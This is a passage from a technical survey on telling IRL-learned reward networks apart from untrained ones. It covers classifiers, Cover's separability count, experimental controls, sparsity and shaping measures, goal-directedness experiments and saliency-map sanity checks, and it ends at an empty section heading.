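A hyperplane with an offset can do much better when the learned rewards share a task. Suppose we rescale each reward function in the ten-cell example by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the networks are wide and the cells have perpendicular descriptions, the random rewards are spread evenly over a sphere. Learned rewards for cell 7 cluster around a single point on it, the rescaled version of the reward that is 1 for cell 7 and 0 elsewhere. A hyperplane can separate off the part of the sphere where the correlation with that point is above 0.8, which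 contains the learned rewards but only about 0.27% of the random ones.

This hyperplane detects a preference for cell 7. A perfect reward for cell 2 has a correlation of −1/9 with one for cell 7, so the classifier would label it random. To recognise learned rewards in general, a researcher could pool demonstrations of many tasks. If all ten goals are equally common, however, the ten learned rewards average to the same value in every cell. After we subtract the mean, the learned group is centred at zero, as is the random group.

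The table gives the results for learned rewards of exactly 1 for the goal and 0 elsewhere, after the same rescaling:

| Learned rewards | Classifier | Learned rewards recognised | Random rewards recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 7 only | Best hyperplane through the origin | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Cell 7 only | Hyperplane at a correlation of 0.8 | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| All ten goals | Best hyperplane with any offset | 90% | 62% | 76% |
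| All ten goals | Threshold on the highest reward | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

With all ten goals, even the best hyperplane separates learned from random rewards poorly. It labels a reward "learned" if the value at one particular cell, say cell 7, is at least a third of a standard deviation below the average. This is true of the nine learned rewards with a different goal, but also of 38% of random rewards. With the noise left over from a He initialisation, the best accuracy falls to about two thirds.

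The nonlinear classifier labels a reward function "learned" if its highest value is more than 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, wherever that value occurs. If the ten values were first sorted from highest to lowest, this rule would become a hyperplane, because the highest value would always come first. The result of a linear test can therefore depend on how the researcher orders the values, so a failed linear test on pooled tasks doesn't show that learned and random reward functions are indistinguishable.

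Sometimes no classifier can reliably tell learned rewards from random ones. A bias-free ReLU network that receives only the cell number computes a straight line both before and after training. If the goal is cell 10, its learned reward is a rising line, like the rewards of half of all untrained networks. After rescaling, these lines are identical, so no classifier can have a balanced accuracy above 75%, even if the learned reward is correct.

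### Small samples are nearly always separable

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways of dividing points into two groups a hyperplane through the origin can reproduce. For p points in N dimensions, the number is

C(p, N) = 2 × [C₀ + C₁ + … + C_{N−1}]

where C_k is the number of ways to choose k items from p − 1. The points have to be in general position, which here means that any N of them are linearly independent. There are 2^p ways to label p points, so C(p, N)/2^p is the probability that a completely random labelling is separable.

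Twenty points in ten dimensions give exactly one half. Suppose a researcher evaluates ten learned and ten random rewards on ten transitions and finds a hyperplane through the origin that separates them perfectly. If the labels had nothing to do with the rewards, such a hyperplane would still exist about half the time. An offset adds one more adjustable number and raises the chance to about 68%. (Subtracting each reward's mean has the opposite effect, because it removes one dimension.)

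The problem gets worse with more transitions, because each transition adds a dimension. If there are at least as many dimensions as networks and the points are in general position, every labelling is linearly separable. Twenty networks evaluated on 100 transitions will therefore be separable even if training had no effect.

For large samples, *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of notes on the result, gives the approximation

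C(p, N)/2^p ≈ ½[1 + erf(N√(2/p) − √(p/2))]

Here erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero. With 100 dimensions, the probability is one half for 200 networks but less than one in a thousand for 250. Perfectly separating 250 networks would therefore be strong evidence that the labels matter, but perfectly separating 150 would be almost no evidence.

The relevant number of dimensions can be smaller than the number of transitions, because canonicalisation removes some directions and smooth networks give similar rewards to similar states. Cover's count then doesn't apply directly. A researcher can measure the chance of accidental separation on the actual rewards by repeatedly shuffling the "learned" and "random" labels and checking how often the two groups are still linearly separable.

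### Weight space: trained networks against untrained ones

A researcher could also give the classifier the reward network's weights instead of its outputs, but many different lists of weights compute the same reward. For example, reordering the units of a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list but not the function.

Common initialisation schemes make every order of the units in a hidden layer equally likely. Ordinary training treats these units alike, so every order is still equally likely in trained networks. With unlimited data, a linear classifier such as logistic regression therefore gains nothing by giving different coefficients to different units of the same hidden layer.

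A network with 64 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 8,385 weights and biases. If the classifier's coefficients must be the same for every unit in a hidden layer, it can use only 69 sums of these parameters, such as the sum of all weights leaving a given input.

In the lazy regime, where every weight stays close to its starting value, even these sums contain almost no information. Suppose the ten cells have perpendicular descriptions of equal length and the initial rewards are close to zero. The gradient for every hidden-layer weight contains output weights as factors, which are as likely to be negative as positive, so the change averages to about zero across networks. The gradient for an output weight is the activity of its hidden unit, which on average is the same for all ten cells. The cells' error signals sum to zero, so this change also averages to about zero. Trained and untrained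 networks then have nearly the same average weights, even if every trained network learned that cell 7 is the goal. Training creates relationships between weights, such as larger output weights for units that respond strongly to cell 7, and a hyperplane can't detect these.

Outside the lazy regime, the sums can shift, but the 75% limit for hyperplanes through the origin still applies because an untrained network is as likely to start with any list of weights as with its negative.

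An informal experiment also suggests that goals do not correspond to simple directions in weight space. The forum post *Trying to isolate objectives* describes an agent trained on one reward and then on another. The author took the agent's weights from the end of the first phase and subtracted the weight changes from the second, hoping the agent would then avoid the second reward. After some retraining to restore its general competence, the agent showed no tendency to do so. This is what one would expect if the relationship between weights and goals is not linear, but it is weak evidence about reward networks, because the network computed a policy and the author describes much of the work as poorly thought out.

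Nonlinear classifiers can learn a lot from a network's weights. *MLDS* (2021) trained several to identify which simulated machine had produced a network's training data, using 1,000 example networks per machine. With five machines, accuracy ranged from 87% to 100%, depending on the classifier. With 100 machines, where guessing would give 1%, a small neural network reached 46%, a naive Bayes classifier 23%, a random forest 5% and a decision tree 3%. The classifiers used default settings, so tuning would probably raise these scores.

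The best type of classifier varies between datasets. *An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research* (2025) contains 10,000 networks, each of which recognises one class of images. Naive Bayes identified the class from a network's weights better than any other method, and a deep network did poorly. If a researcher tries only one classifier and it finds no difference, that is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

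Weights also contain information about how training went. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) used a collection of 120,000 small image classifiers to predict accuracy from simple statistics of the weights, with an R² above 0.98 (1 would be perfect prediction). Statistics such as the variance of a layer's weights don't depend on the order of the units, so they avoid the main obstacle to separating networks with a hyperplane. *Classifying the classifier* (2020) trained classifiers on weights to infer details of the training setup.

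These datasets compare trained networks with one another, and telling trained networks from untrained ones is probably easier. An untrained layer with 4,096 weights has a mean squared weight within a few per cent of the value its initialisation scheme sets, so a change of 10% would stand out. But training on meaningless demonstrations can also change the weights by that much, so a classifier's high accuracy on weights would be weaker evidence of a useful reward than high accuracy on outputs.

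### Controls for a classification experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that classifies reward networks as IRL-trained or untrained. The closest experiment, in Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), classifies policies instead. The controls below come from the calculations above and from experiments in related areas.

A reward classifier should be tested on networks that played no part in training it. If it is tested only on new transitions from networks it has already seen, it may do well by recognising those individual networks, and then fail on others. Borji (2022), in *Logits are predictive of network type*, trained a classifier to identify which of several image networks had produced a given list of output scores. On new images it did far better than chance, and the task was easier when the networks had random weights. But a classifier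 trained on one set of weights was of little use for the same architectures with different weights.

If the random rewards are the starting points of the learned ones, each trained network and its starting point should be on the same side of the train/test split. Otherwise the classifier might label a test network using traces of a starting point it shares with a training network.

The test set also has to be large enough. Random rewards take very little compute to generate, whereas each learned reward requires a full IRL run, so the learned group will usually be smaller. If a classifier recognises 20 out of 20 new learned rewards, its true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 86%. The untrained group needs many seeds too. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) measured the size of a geometric structure (a directed simplicial complex) built from a small network's representation of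 its inputs. For one architecture, with three untrained networks and four sets of inputs, five of the twelve untrained structures were larger than the corresponding trained one. The sizes varied widely between seeds, so a comparison with a single untrained network could have found either the trained or the untrained structure to be larger.

The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "learned" and "random", retrains the classifier, and measures its accuracy on the test networks. Repeating this many times gives a null distribution for the accuracy, and the rank of the real labels' accuracy gives the p-value as before. If the networks are paired, the researcher should swap labels only within pairs.

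Shuffling the labels also exposes the problem that Cover's count implies. If 20 networks with 100 outputs each are perfectly separable under the true labels, they will usually be perfectly separable under shuffled labels too. A classifier trained on the shuffled labels should be only about 50% accurate on test networks.

Training usually makes rewards larger, and a classifier may detect only this difference in scale. The forum post *Measuring coherence and goal-directedness in RL policies* reports a similar problem with tables of estimated returns from two kinds of reward function, 50 tables of each kind. One kind had much smaller numbers, and it was unclear whether this was related to the property of interest, so the classifier received only the action with the highest estimate in each state. Doing the same with reward networks would discard too much information. It is better to canonicalise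 each reward and then divide it by its standard deviation, counting constant rewards separately.

**It helps to train the classifier on one initialisation scheme and test it on another**, because without normalisation it may detect only the scale of the rewards. In the ten-cell example, suppose the networks start from PyTorch's default weights and training stops when the model predicts cell 7 with probability one half. Cell 7's reward is then about 2.2 above the others, so the learned rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.66, compared with 0.07 for the untrained ones. A nonlinear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly by thresholding the standard deviation at 0.35. But untrained networks with He weights have a standard deviation of about 1, so the same classifier would label nearly all of them "learned".

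A hyperplane is less vulnerable. One placed halfway between the two groups, where the gap between cell 7 and the average of the other cells is 1.1, mislabels only about 15% of the untrained He-initialized networks.

After normalisation, some of these tests are too easy to be informative. Untrained ReLU networks without biases differ only in scale across He, Xavier and PyTorch-default weights, so normalisation removes the difference between their rewards. Only the learned rewards still differ between these schemes, because they retain different amounts of the initial reward. Schemes that change the shape of the untrained rewards, such as adding large biases before a tanh output, also test the random group. The researcher should report the accuracy for every pair of schemes, since an average could hide a complete failure on one pair.

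The test should also include networks trained on demonstrations from agents that move at random, with everything else the same as for the other trained networks. If the classifier labels these networks "learned" too, its accuracy is not evidence that the rewards reflect a demonstrator's goal.

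## Do learned rewards have a recognisable structure?

The classifiers in the previous section need many trained networks as examples. A researcher with a single learned reward can instead decide in advance what a reward function for a real goal should look like, and check whether the learned one fits better than random ones do. The usual guesses are that it gives reward in only a few states, changes gradually from one state to the next, or has a short description. These checks don't need demonstrations or a known true reward, but a correct reward can fail any of them.

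### Sparsity, smoothness and compressibility

A reward function is sparse if almost all of its values are zero. Adding a constant to every reward removes the zeros without changing behaviour, so a measure of sparsity should ignore constants and scale. One option is

sparsity ratio = (mean of |r(s) − m|) / (standard deviation of r)

where m is the median reward. A lower ratio means a sparser reward. In the ten-cell example, a reward of 1 for cell 7 and 0 elsewhere has a mean distance of 0.1 from its median and a standard deviation of 0.3. The ratio is 0.33, the lowest that ten cells allow. Ten independent, normally distributed rewards have an average ratio of 0.80 and almost never come close to 0.33. The reward learned from He weights scores about 0.48 despite the noise left over from its random start, so it would also pass easily.

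Smoothness compares the rewards of states that the agent can move between:

roughness = (mean of (r(s) − r(s′))² over linked states) / (variance of r)

This is useless in the ten-cell example, because the agent can go from any cell to any cell. The ratio is then exactly 2 for every reward function. Suppose instead that the cells form a row and the agent moves one cell at a time. The two measures then give:

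| Reward on a row of ten cells | Sparsity ratio | Roughness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for cell 7, 0 elsewhere | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Independent random rewards (average) | 0.80 | 2.22 |
| Minus the distance to cell 7 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Straight line, from an untrained network | 0.87 | 0.12 |

The first and third rewards both send the agent to cell 7. Compared with noise, one is sparser but rougher, and the other is smoother but slightly less sparse. The smoothest reward comes from an untrained network that takes the cell number as input.

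A reward's compressibility is the number of bits we save by describing it more briefly than listing every value in a table. If we round each reward to one of 256 levels, a table of ten rewards takes 80 bits. The sparse reward needs only about 11 bits, 3.3 to name one of ten cells and 8 to give its value. Few tables can be shortened this much, because there are few short descriptions and each describes only one table. The fraction of all possible tables that can be shortened by c bits or more is less than 2^(1−c). For c = 20, that is fewer than one in 500,000.

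This calculation assumes that all tables are equally likely, which isn't true of untrained networks. Teney and colleagues found that most random ReLU networks compute highly compressible functions. Training could also make a reward more complex under the strict definition of description length, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the function. A short program can print an untrained network's rewards because it needs only the network's code and the random seed, while the obvious program for a trained network also needs the demonstrations. Ordinary compression software can't recover the seed, so in practice the measured length depends on which regularities the software can detect.

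### Searching for a simpler equivalent reward

Potential shaping can hide a simple reward, as in the noisy ten-cell example, where the 100 values looked like random stripes. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search through all the rewards that differ from the learned one only by shaping, and keep the one that is easiest to read. If r′ is the reward after shaping by a potential Φ, they look for the Φ that minimises a cost J(r′). They use two costs, each an average over transitions:

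J_sparse = E[f(r′(s, a, s′))]

J_smooth = E[f(r′(s, a, s′) − r′(s′, a′, s″))]

The smoothness cost compares the rewards of two consecutive transitions. The function f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|). Φ is a table with one number per state in small environments and a neural network in larger ones. Gradient descent adjusts only Φ, so the method works with any reward function that a computer can evaluate.

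Minimising the average of |r′| removes all ten random numbers from the noisy ten-cell reward. This leaves a reward of exactly 4.51 for entering cell 7 and 0 for every other move, and the average absolute reward falls from roughly 100 to 0.45.

Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on hand-written rewards in a 10 × 10 grid. In the Goal task, the reward was 1 on a single square and 0 elsewhere. They added three kinds of shaping to it, based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and random numbers. In each case the method recovered something close to the original. It also worked in the Path task, where the reward favours a diagonal route to the goal. Although that reward isn't sparse, it scores lower than its shaped versions on the measure the method minimises.

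The results were worse for learned rewards. On the same two tasks, Jenner and Gleave trained some rewards on simulated comparisons between clips of behaviour and others on simulated demonstrations, using AIRL. Preprocessing made the goal somewhat easier to see in the rewards learned from comparisons, but they remained very noisy. The AIRL rewards differed even more from the true reward, and no shaping could remove the difference. They conclude that neither method had simply learned a shaped version of the true reward.

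This is the closest thing to a direct structural test of IRL rewards, and it suggests that a reward learned from successful demonstrations can still look unstructured. But it has no untrained baseline, and its evidence is heat maps that the reader has to judge by eye. Some of the noise may come from storing the reward as a table with a separate entry for every transition, because entries for transitions that neither the demonstrator nor the AIRL policy makes keep their starting values.

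In a third task, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the rewards were learned only from preferences. Preprocessing made them much simpler, though some noise remained. The same preprocessing recovered clean signals from shaped versions of the true reward, so the remaining noise probably reflects errors in the learned rewards.

A researcher could turn this method into a test by running the same search on the learned reward and on every random one, then comparing the lowest costs. The costs first need a common scale. Jenner and Gleave don't rescale the rewards, so an untrained network with PyTorch's default weights would get a low cost just because its outputs are small. Dividing by the standard deviation of the raw reward doesn't solve this, because shaping can make that standard deviation arbitrarily large. The researcher needs to divide by a measure of size that shaping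 can't affect.

### Shaping as a gradient

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) provides such a measure by treating an environment as a graph, with states as points and possible transitions as arrows between them. A potential assigns a number to each state, and a reward function assigns a number to each transition. The paper defines the gradient of a potential Φ as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping term. Just as the total of an ordinary gradient along a path depends only on the path's two ends, the discounted total of this gradient along an infinite path depends only on the starting state.

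The framework also defines a curl, which can detect an empty reward, meaning one that consists only of shaping and so makes every policy optimal. For a pair of two-step paths with the same start and end states, the curl is the return of the first path minus the return of the second. If the reward is pure shaping, the curl is zero for every such pair. The converse holds if, for any two states the agent can reach in one move from the same state, there is a common state it can reach from both in one more move.

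In the ten-cell example, we can compare two routes from cell 4 to cell 2, one via cell 7 and the other via cell 3. Under the noisy reward, their returns differ by log 0.91 − log 0.01 = 4.51. All the random numbers cancel, so a researcher can find the signal without first canonicalising the reward. However, the curl of an untrained network is almost never zero everywhere, so this check only detects rewards that have collapsed.

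To isolate the part of a reward that shaping can't explain, Jenner and colleagues define its divergence. If all states and transitions have equal weight, the formula is

div R(s) = (sum of rewards on arrows leaving s) − γ × (sum of rewards on arrows entering s)

"Calculus on MDPs: Potential Shaping as a Gradient" proves that every reward function can be split in exactly one way into a shaping term and a remainder with zero divergence. Of all the rewards that differ from the original only by shaping, the remainder has the smallest sum of squares. Finding it requires solving a system of linear equations, one per state. Unlike EPIC, this method never evaluates the reward on impossible transitions. DARD can also use transitions outside the data, and its result can differ from the original reward by more than shaping, whereas the remainder always differs by shaping alone.

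For the reward that gives 1 for entering cell 7, the remainder is:

| Move | Reward with zero divergence |
|---|---|
| Staying in cell 7 | 0.94 |
| Entering cell 7 from another cell | 0.45 |
| Leaving cell 7 | 0.39 |
| Any other move | −0.10 |

The sum of squares has fallen by half, but no value is zero any more, and leaving the goal now has a positive reward. The policy is unchanged, because an agent that leaves gives up the larger reward for staying. Rewards in this form are easy to compare but hard to interpret, so Jenner and Gleave minimise absolute values instead of squares.

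The root mean square of the remainder provides the missing scale. Dividing the lowest average absolute reward from the sparsity search by this value gives 0.45 for both the simple and the noisy ten-cell reward, compared with roughly 0.8 for a table of 100 independent random rewards.

Shaping is also the only term a researcher can safely remove when the transition probabilities are unknown. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that no other added term preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Their proof allowed jumps between any two states, but Jenner and colleagues show that the result still holds when some transitions are known to be impossible, as long as the agent could have separate actions for reaching different successors. In a grid with unknown walls, for example, adding any term other than shaping could change the best policy for some arrangement of the walls.

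### Dense goals and sparse mistakes

Many real goals don't have sparse rewards. A robot that should run fast earns reward at almost every step, and a driver always cares about speed, comfort and distance to other cars. Jenner and Gleave describe low costs as sufficient but not necessary for interpretability. For example, a reward with one value in one region and another elsewhere is easy to understand, even if neither value is zero. A high cost is therefore weak evidence against a learned reward, and Jenner and Gleave recommend computing several costs.

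A sparse reward can also be misleading. If a faulty robot gets stuck in a corner, maximum-entropy IRL will give that corner a high reward, and the result will look like a sparse goal. A reward that marks a demonstrator's path to a door is sparse in a large room, but an agent maximising it could stop halfway. Even an untrained network can produce sparse rewards, because passing its output through a ReLU sets about half of them to exactly zero on average.

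Learned rewards can be smoother or rougher than random ones, so researchers have to use their knowledge of the task to decide which difference to test for. Untrained networks already tend to compute smooth functions, so learning a sparse goal usually makes a reward rougher. A one-sided test for greater smoothness would then give a p-value close to 1 even though learning had succeeded. Networks trained on aimless demonstrations are also a useful control here.

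### Policies from random rewards

A reward function may look irregular and still produce recognisable behaviour, so another approach is to look for structure in the policy. In the forum post *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024) note that every policy is optimal for some reward function, such as one that gives 1 to each action the policy takes and 0 to all others. Asking whether a policy has a goal is therefore uninformative, so they ask how much more likely the policy is to result from optimising a random reward than from choosing actions at random.

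Xu and Rivera build their experiments on this idea. They generate policies in three ways:

- Uniform policy sampling (UPS) picks a random action for every state.
- Uniform reward sampling (URS) gives every transition a random reward between −1 and 1 and then finds an optimal policy.
- Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) does the same, but gives random rewards to only some of the transitions and zero to the rest.

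The goal-directedness of a policy π is then a likelihood ratio:

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)

Estimating G directly is impractical because very few random rewards make any particular policy optimal. Instead, a researcher can generate equal numbers of URS and UPS policies and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a policy probability p of coming from URS, Bayes' rule gives G = p/(1 − p). A value of 1 means the two origins are equally likely. Replacing URS with USS makes G compare sparse rewards with random actions, and dividing one version of G by the other compares sparse rewards with dense ones.

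The ratio G can be enormous. Suppose each of the ten cells has a random reward for entering it. The optimal policy is always to go to the best cell, so "go to cell 7 from everywhere" has a probability of 1/10 under URS. There are 10¹⁰ ways to assign one of ten moves to each cell, so the same policy has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ under UPS, and G is a billion. A classifier would have to output a probability of 0.999999999, and small numerical errors would greatly change the estimate. For this reason, Xu and Rivera suggest using intermediate baselines, such as comparing sparse rewards with dense ones rather than with random actions.

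However, this ratio cannot distinguish learned rewards from random ones, because the best policy for a random reward is a URS policy. An untrained reward network can therefore produce behaviour that scores as highly goal-directed. The comparison between sparse and dense rewards is more relevant because it might detect a learned reward that is sparse.

But it is often hard to tell from the policy how sparse the reward was. In the ten-cell example, suppose a sparse reward gives random values to between one and ten cells, with each number equally likely, and zero to the others. Usually at least one of these values is positive, and the best policy is again to go to a single cell. A sparse reward can be recognised only when every random value is negative and the agent is indifferent among several cells with zero reward. This happens in about a tenth of the sparse group, so even the best possible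 classifier would be right only about 55% of the time.

### Self-loops in 10,000 small environments

For the main experiment, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 environments with ten states and four actions. Every action had a single fixed outcome, at least one action in each state left the agent where it was, and the discount factor was 0.9. They computed optimal policies for random rewards in half of the environments and used random policies in the other half. They then trained a logistic regression and a neural network with three layers of 64 units to tell the two halves apart.

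The classifiers received different sets of inputs. One set contained the whole policy and the transition table. Another contained the number of steps the agent takes from each state before it enters a loop, and the length of that loop. The remaining inputs were the number of self-loops (states where the policy stays put) and the number of states directly reachable from those that the policy visits.

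Self-loops were the best predictor, followed by the number of reachable states and then the distance to a loop. Combining inputs raised accuracy by only one to four percentage points. With well-chosen features, the neural network did not significantly outperform logistic regression, which separates the classes with a hyperplane.

Policies with many self-loops were more likely to be random. This makes sense because a random policy stays put in at least a quarter of states on average, whereas an optimal policy stays only where the reward is good enough. Xu and Rivera tentatively connect the result to earlier work on power-seeking, which suggests that optimal policies tend to keep their options open. How well self-loops distinguish random policies from optimal ones also depends on the environment. In the ten-cell example, a policy that goes to cell 7 has exactly one self-loop, and a random policy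 also has one on average.

Xu, Ngo and Soto could not separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones with their classifiers. They report that the two kinds of sampling gave very similar results in these environments, as the ten-cell calculation would suggest.

They also tried an environment with random transition probabilities and no guaranteed self-loops. They drew 10,000 random rewards, computed the best policy for each, and found that the most common policy appeared only one to three times. They concluded that the policies were spread roughly evenly, which would make them hard to distinguish from random ones. This is a weak test, because ten states and four actions allow about a million policies. Even if only a fifth of these could ever be optimal, typically no policy would appear more than three times in 10,000 draws. A classifier might still find a difference that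 this count misses.

### The Taxi experiment

Xu and Rivera next used Taxi, a standard test environment with 500 states and six actions, in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. They trained 50 agents on sparse rewards, which were near zero in 99% of states, and 50 on dense rewards, with 10,000 episodes per agent. The agents' estimated returns were again much smaller for sparse rewards, so Xu and Rivera gave the classifiers only the best action in each state. The classifiers were graph neural networks, which use information about how the states connect.

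Some classifiers separated the two groups well, with a test loss below 0.2, compared with about 0.69 for guessing. The researchers kept every classifier with a test loss below 0.6 for later tests. Because they used the test policies to choose these classifiers, the loss on new policies would probably be higher.

The more revealing tests used other policies. Xu and Rivera trained agents on Taxi's normal reward, which gives +20 for a correct delivery, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off and −1 otherwise. They expected this fairly sparse reward to raise the score, but the classifiers rated the agents as strongly dense. Their explanation is that a taxi can earn the +20 only once, while an agent with a random sparse reward can return to its best state repeatedly. To their surprise, the ratings became even more strongly dense when they replaced about half of the actions that kept the taxi in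 place with actions that moved it.

They then changed 70 to 80 actions at random in each policy, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. A measure of goal-directedness should have fallen, but the ratings stayed about the same. Next they swapped all the actions in pairs, which ruined the route but left the taxi stationary in the same states. The ratings still didn't change. Xu and Rivera take this as strong evidence that the classifiers had learned to detect how often a policy stays put, which differs between the two training groups but indicates little about whether a policy pursues a goal.

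The effect of longer training is also unclear. In these experiments, the ratings of agents with Taxi's normal reward did not change with training beyond about ten episodes. An earlier, informal version of the experiment gave rewards only in terminal states and trained its example agents for 1,000 episodes. Its ratings of agents with Taxi's normal reward at first moved closer to those of the sparse group, but began to fall after about 10,000 episodes. A rating that measured a stable property of the goal should not fall as an agent gets better at the task.

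### The Llama-2 test

The last experiment replaced policies with the internal activations of Llama-2-7B, an open language model. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned one copy on school mathematics problems with a loss that covered every token, which they treated as a dense reward. For another copy, the loss covered one random token per text, as an analogue of a sparse reward. They trained a classifier to tell the activations of the two copies apart, then tested it on copies fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems.

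As expected, the classifier rated the new model trained on a single token as the sparsest, followed by the one trained on ten tokens and then the one trained on all tokens. Its accuracy exceeded 70% for the dense loss. It labelled a model trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as sparse about 66% of the time.

These figures count activations rather than independently trained models. All the models also started from the same network, and Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may have learned features of their fine-tuning process. A loss on one token provides much less information per step than a loss on every token, so the classifier might be detecting how much training changed the model's weights. Ruling this out would require many independently trained models, matched for the size of their weight changes.

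None of these experiments examined a reward learned by IRL. The first two classified policies, and the third classified the activations of models trained with different losses. To test a learned reward, a researcher could compute the best policy for it and for each of many untrained reward networks in the same environment, then compare features such as the number of self-loops. The random policies in the published experiments are the wrong null distribution for this test, and independent random rewards are also wrong because they lack the smoothness of an untrained network's rewards.

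### Agents and devices

UPS treats every possible policy as equally likely, so it gives no credit for simple habits. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a more demanding alternative. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. An agent chooses actions to achieve a goal, and a device reacts to its inputs according to fixed rules. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, then

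P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the average probability of the observed actions over all the agents under consideration, and M_d is the same average over devices.

They tested this in a grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible agent heads for one balloon by a shortest path but makes mistakes at some unknown rate. Each device considers only its last action and the type of cell in front of it, which gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible sets of rules. The table lists −ln P for each explanation, so a lower number means a better fit:

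| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Acting at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The method recognises a goal even when the route is poor, because the device rules explain the detour less well. To recognise a change of goal, it must also assume that the agent can switch balloons halfway. Without that assumption, the agent's score in the fifth row rises from 30.3 to 92.1 and the device explanation wins.

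The last row shows why a random baseline matters here too. Orseau and colleagues calculate a 92% probability that the random system is a device, but this only means the device explanation is less bad than the other. Choosing uniformly among four actions gives a score of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than the score of either explanation. If we add random choice as a third explanation with equal prior probability, its posterior probability is about 95%.

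Description length also affects whether a goal is a useful explanation. In an example from Orseau and colleagues, a mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network would list a vast number of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Xu and Rivera describe a related definition by Vanessa Kosoy, which compares the length of a goal's description with that of the simplest policy that achieves the goal at least as well as the agent does. In the ten-cell example, both descriptions amount to naming cell 7, so they are about equally long. A perfect demonstrator would therefore score near zero, which shows that a low score can result from an easy task.

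For learned rewards, the most useful part of this approach is the trade-off between simplicity and prediction. In the general version of their theory, Orseau and colleagues give a reward function with a description of L bits a prior weight of 2^(−L), so a reward with a longer description must predict behaviour better to reach the same posterior weight. For the demonstrator who enters cell 7 in 91% of cases, the correct reward gains 1.80 units of log-likelihood per move over a uniform guess, or 2.6 bits. This gain exceeds the 11 bits needed to describe the sparse reward after about five moves. A full table of ten rewards that predicts equally well takes 80 bits, so it needs about 31 moves. An untrained network may have a short description, but about two thirds of networks with He weights predict worse than a uniform guess, so further demonstrations only make them less probable relative to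 that guess.

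## Can the inside of the network show that it was trained?

Most of the tests so far use a reward network's outputs on transitions. A researcher can also inspect a single network's gradients, hidden activations and weights. The standard tools for this can produce convincing results on untrained networks, so they need random baselines as much as the output tests do.

### Saliency maps and the randomisation test

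A saliency map shows how strongly each part of an input affects a network's output. The simplest kind takes the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. Others multiply this derivative by the pixel's value, or blur part of the image and record how much the output changes.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In trained image classifiers, they replaced the output layer's weights with random ones, then those of the layer below, and so on down to the input, computing new maps at each stage. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. A map that explains what the network learned should change as the learned weights are replaced.

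Plain gradients passed this test, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the ReLUs, failed it. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Multiplying the gradient by the input produced maps that still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had become random. Their rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the researchers ignored signs, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The input causes the resemblance, because a pixel with value zero scores zero whatever the weights are. In the ten-cell example with one-hot labels, gradient times input highlights only the cell the agent is entering, for every possible network.

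Whether a method passes the test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then passed, because its maps for the trained network highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those for a random network. The equivalent test for a reward network would use transitions with several prominent objects, only one of which matters to the demonstrator.

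### Applying the test to a reward network

For a reward network, the randomisation test has four steps.

1. Choose a saliency method and a fixed set of realistic transitions.
2. Canonicalise the learned reward and compute a map for each transition.
3. Replace the output layer's weights with a fresh draw from the initialisation scheme, canonicalise again and recompute the maps. Repeat with each layer below until the whole network is random.
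4. At every stage, calculate the rank correlation between the new maps and the original ones, with and without signs.

Without canonicalisation, a map also highlights everything that affects the shaping potential. In the noisy ten-cell example, this would hide the goal.

A method can pass with a correlation above zero. Blurring a blank patch of an image changes nothing, so the patch scores zero under any weights, which makes all maps somewhat alike. The correlation between the maps of two independent untrained networks is therefore a fairer benchmark than zero.

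This test evaluates the saliency method and does not show whether the reward was learned. It would give the same result on a network that had never been trained, because swapping one set of random weights for another also changes the gradients. Once a method has passed, the researcher still needs a statistic, such as the share of the saliency map that falls on the goal, and its null distribution across untrained networks.

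Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the randomisation test on agents that play four Atari games. Most methods depended clearly on the learned weights. The exception was a method that blurs a small circle of the screen and adds up the squared changes in the network's outputs for all actions. Its maps changed little when the output layer was randomised. They became far more sensitive to that layer when Huber and colleagues measured only the change in the chosen action's output.

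A reward network has a single output, so this weakness should not arise. The sum over actions reduces to half the squared change in the reward. But squaring removes the sign, and Adebayo and colleagues found that signs distinguished trained networks from random ones in some methods. It is therefore safer to record whether blurring raises or lowers the reward.

### What Michaud, Gleave and Russell found inside learned rewards

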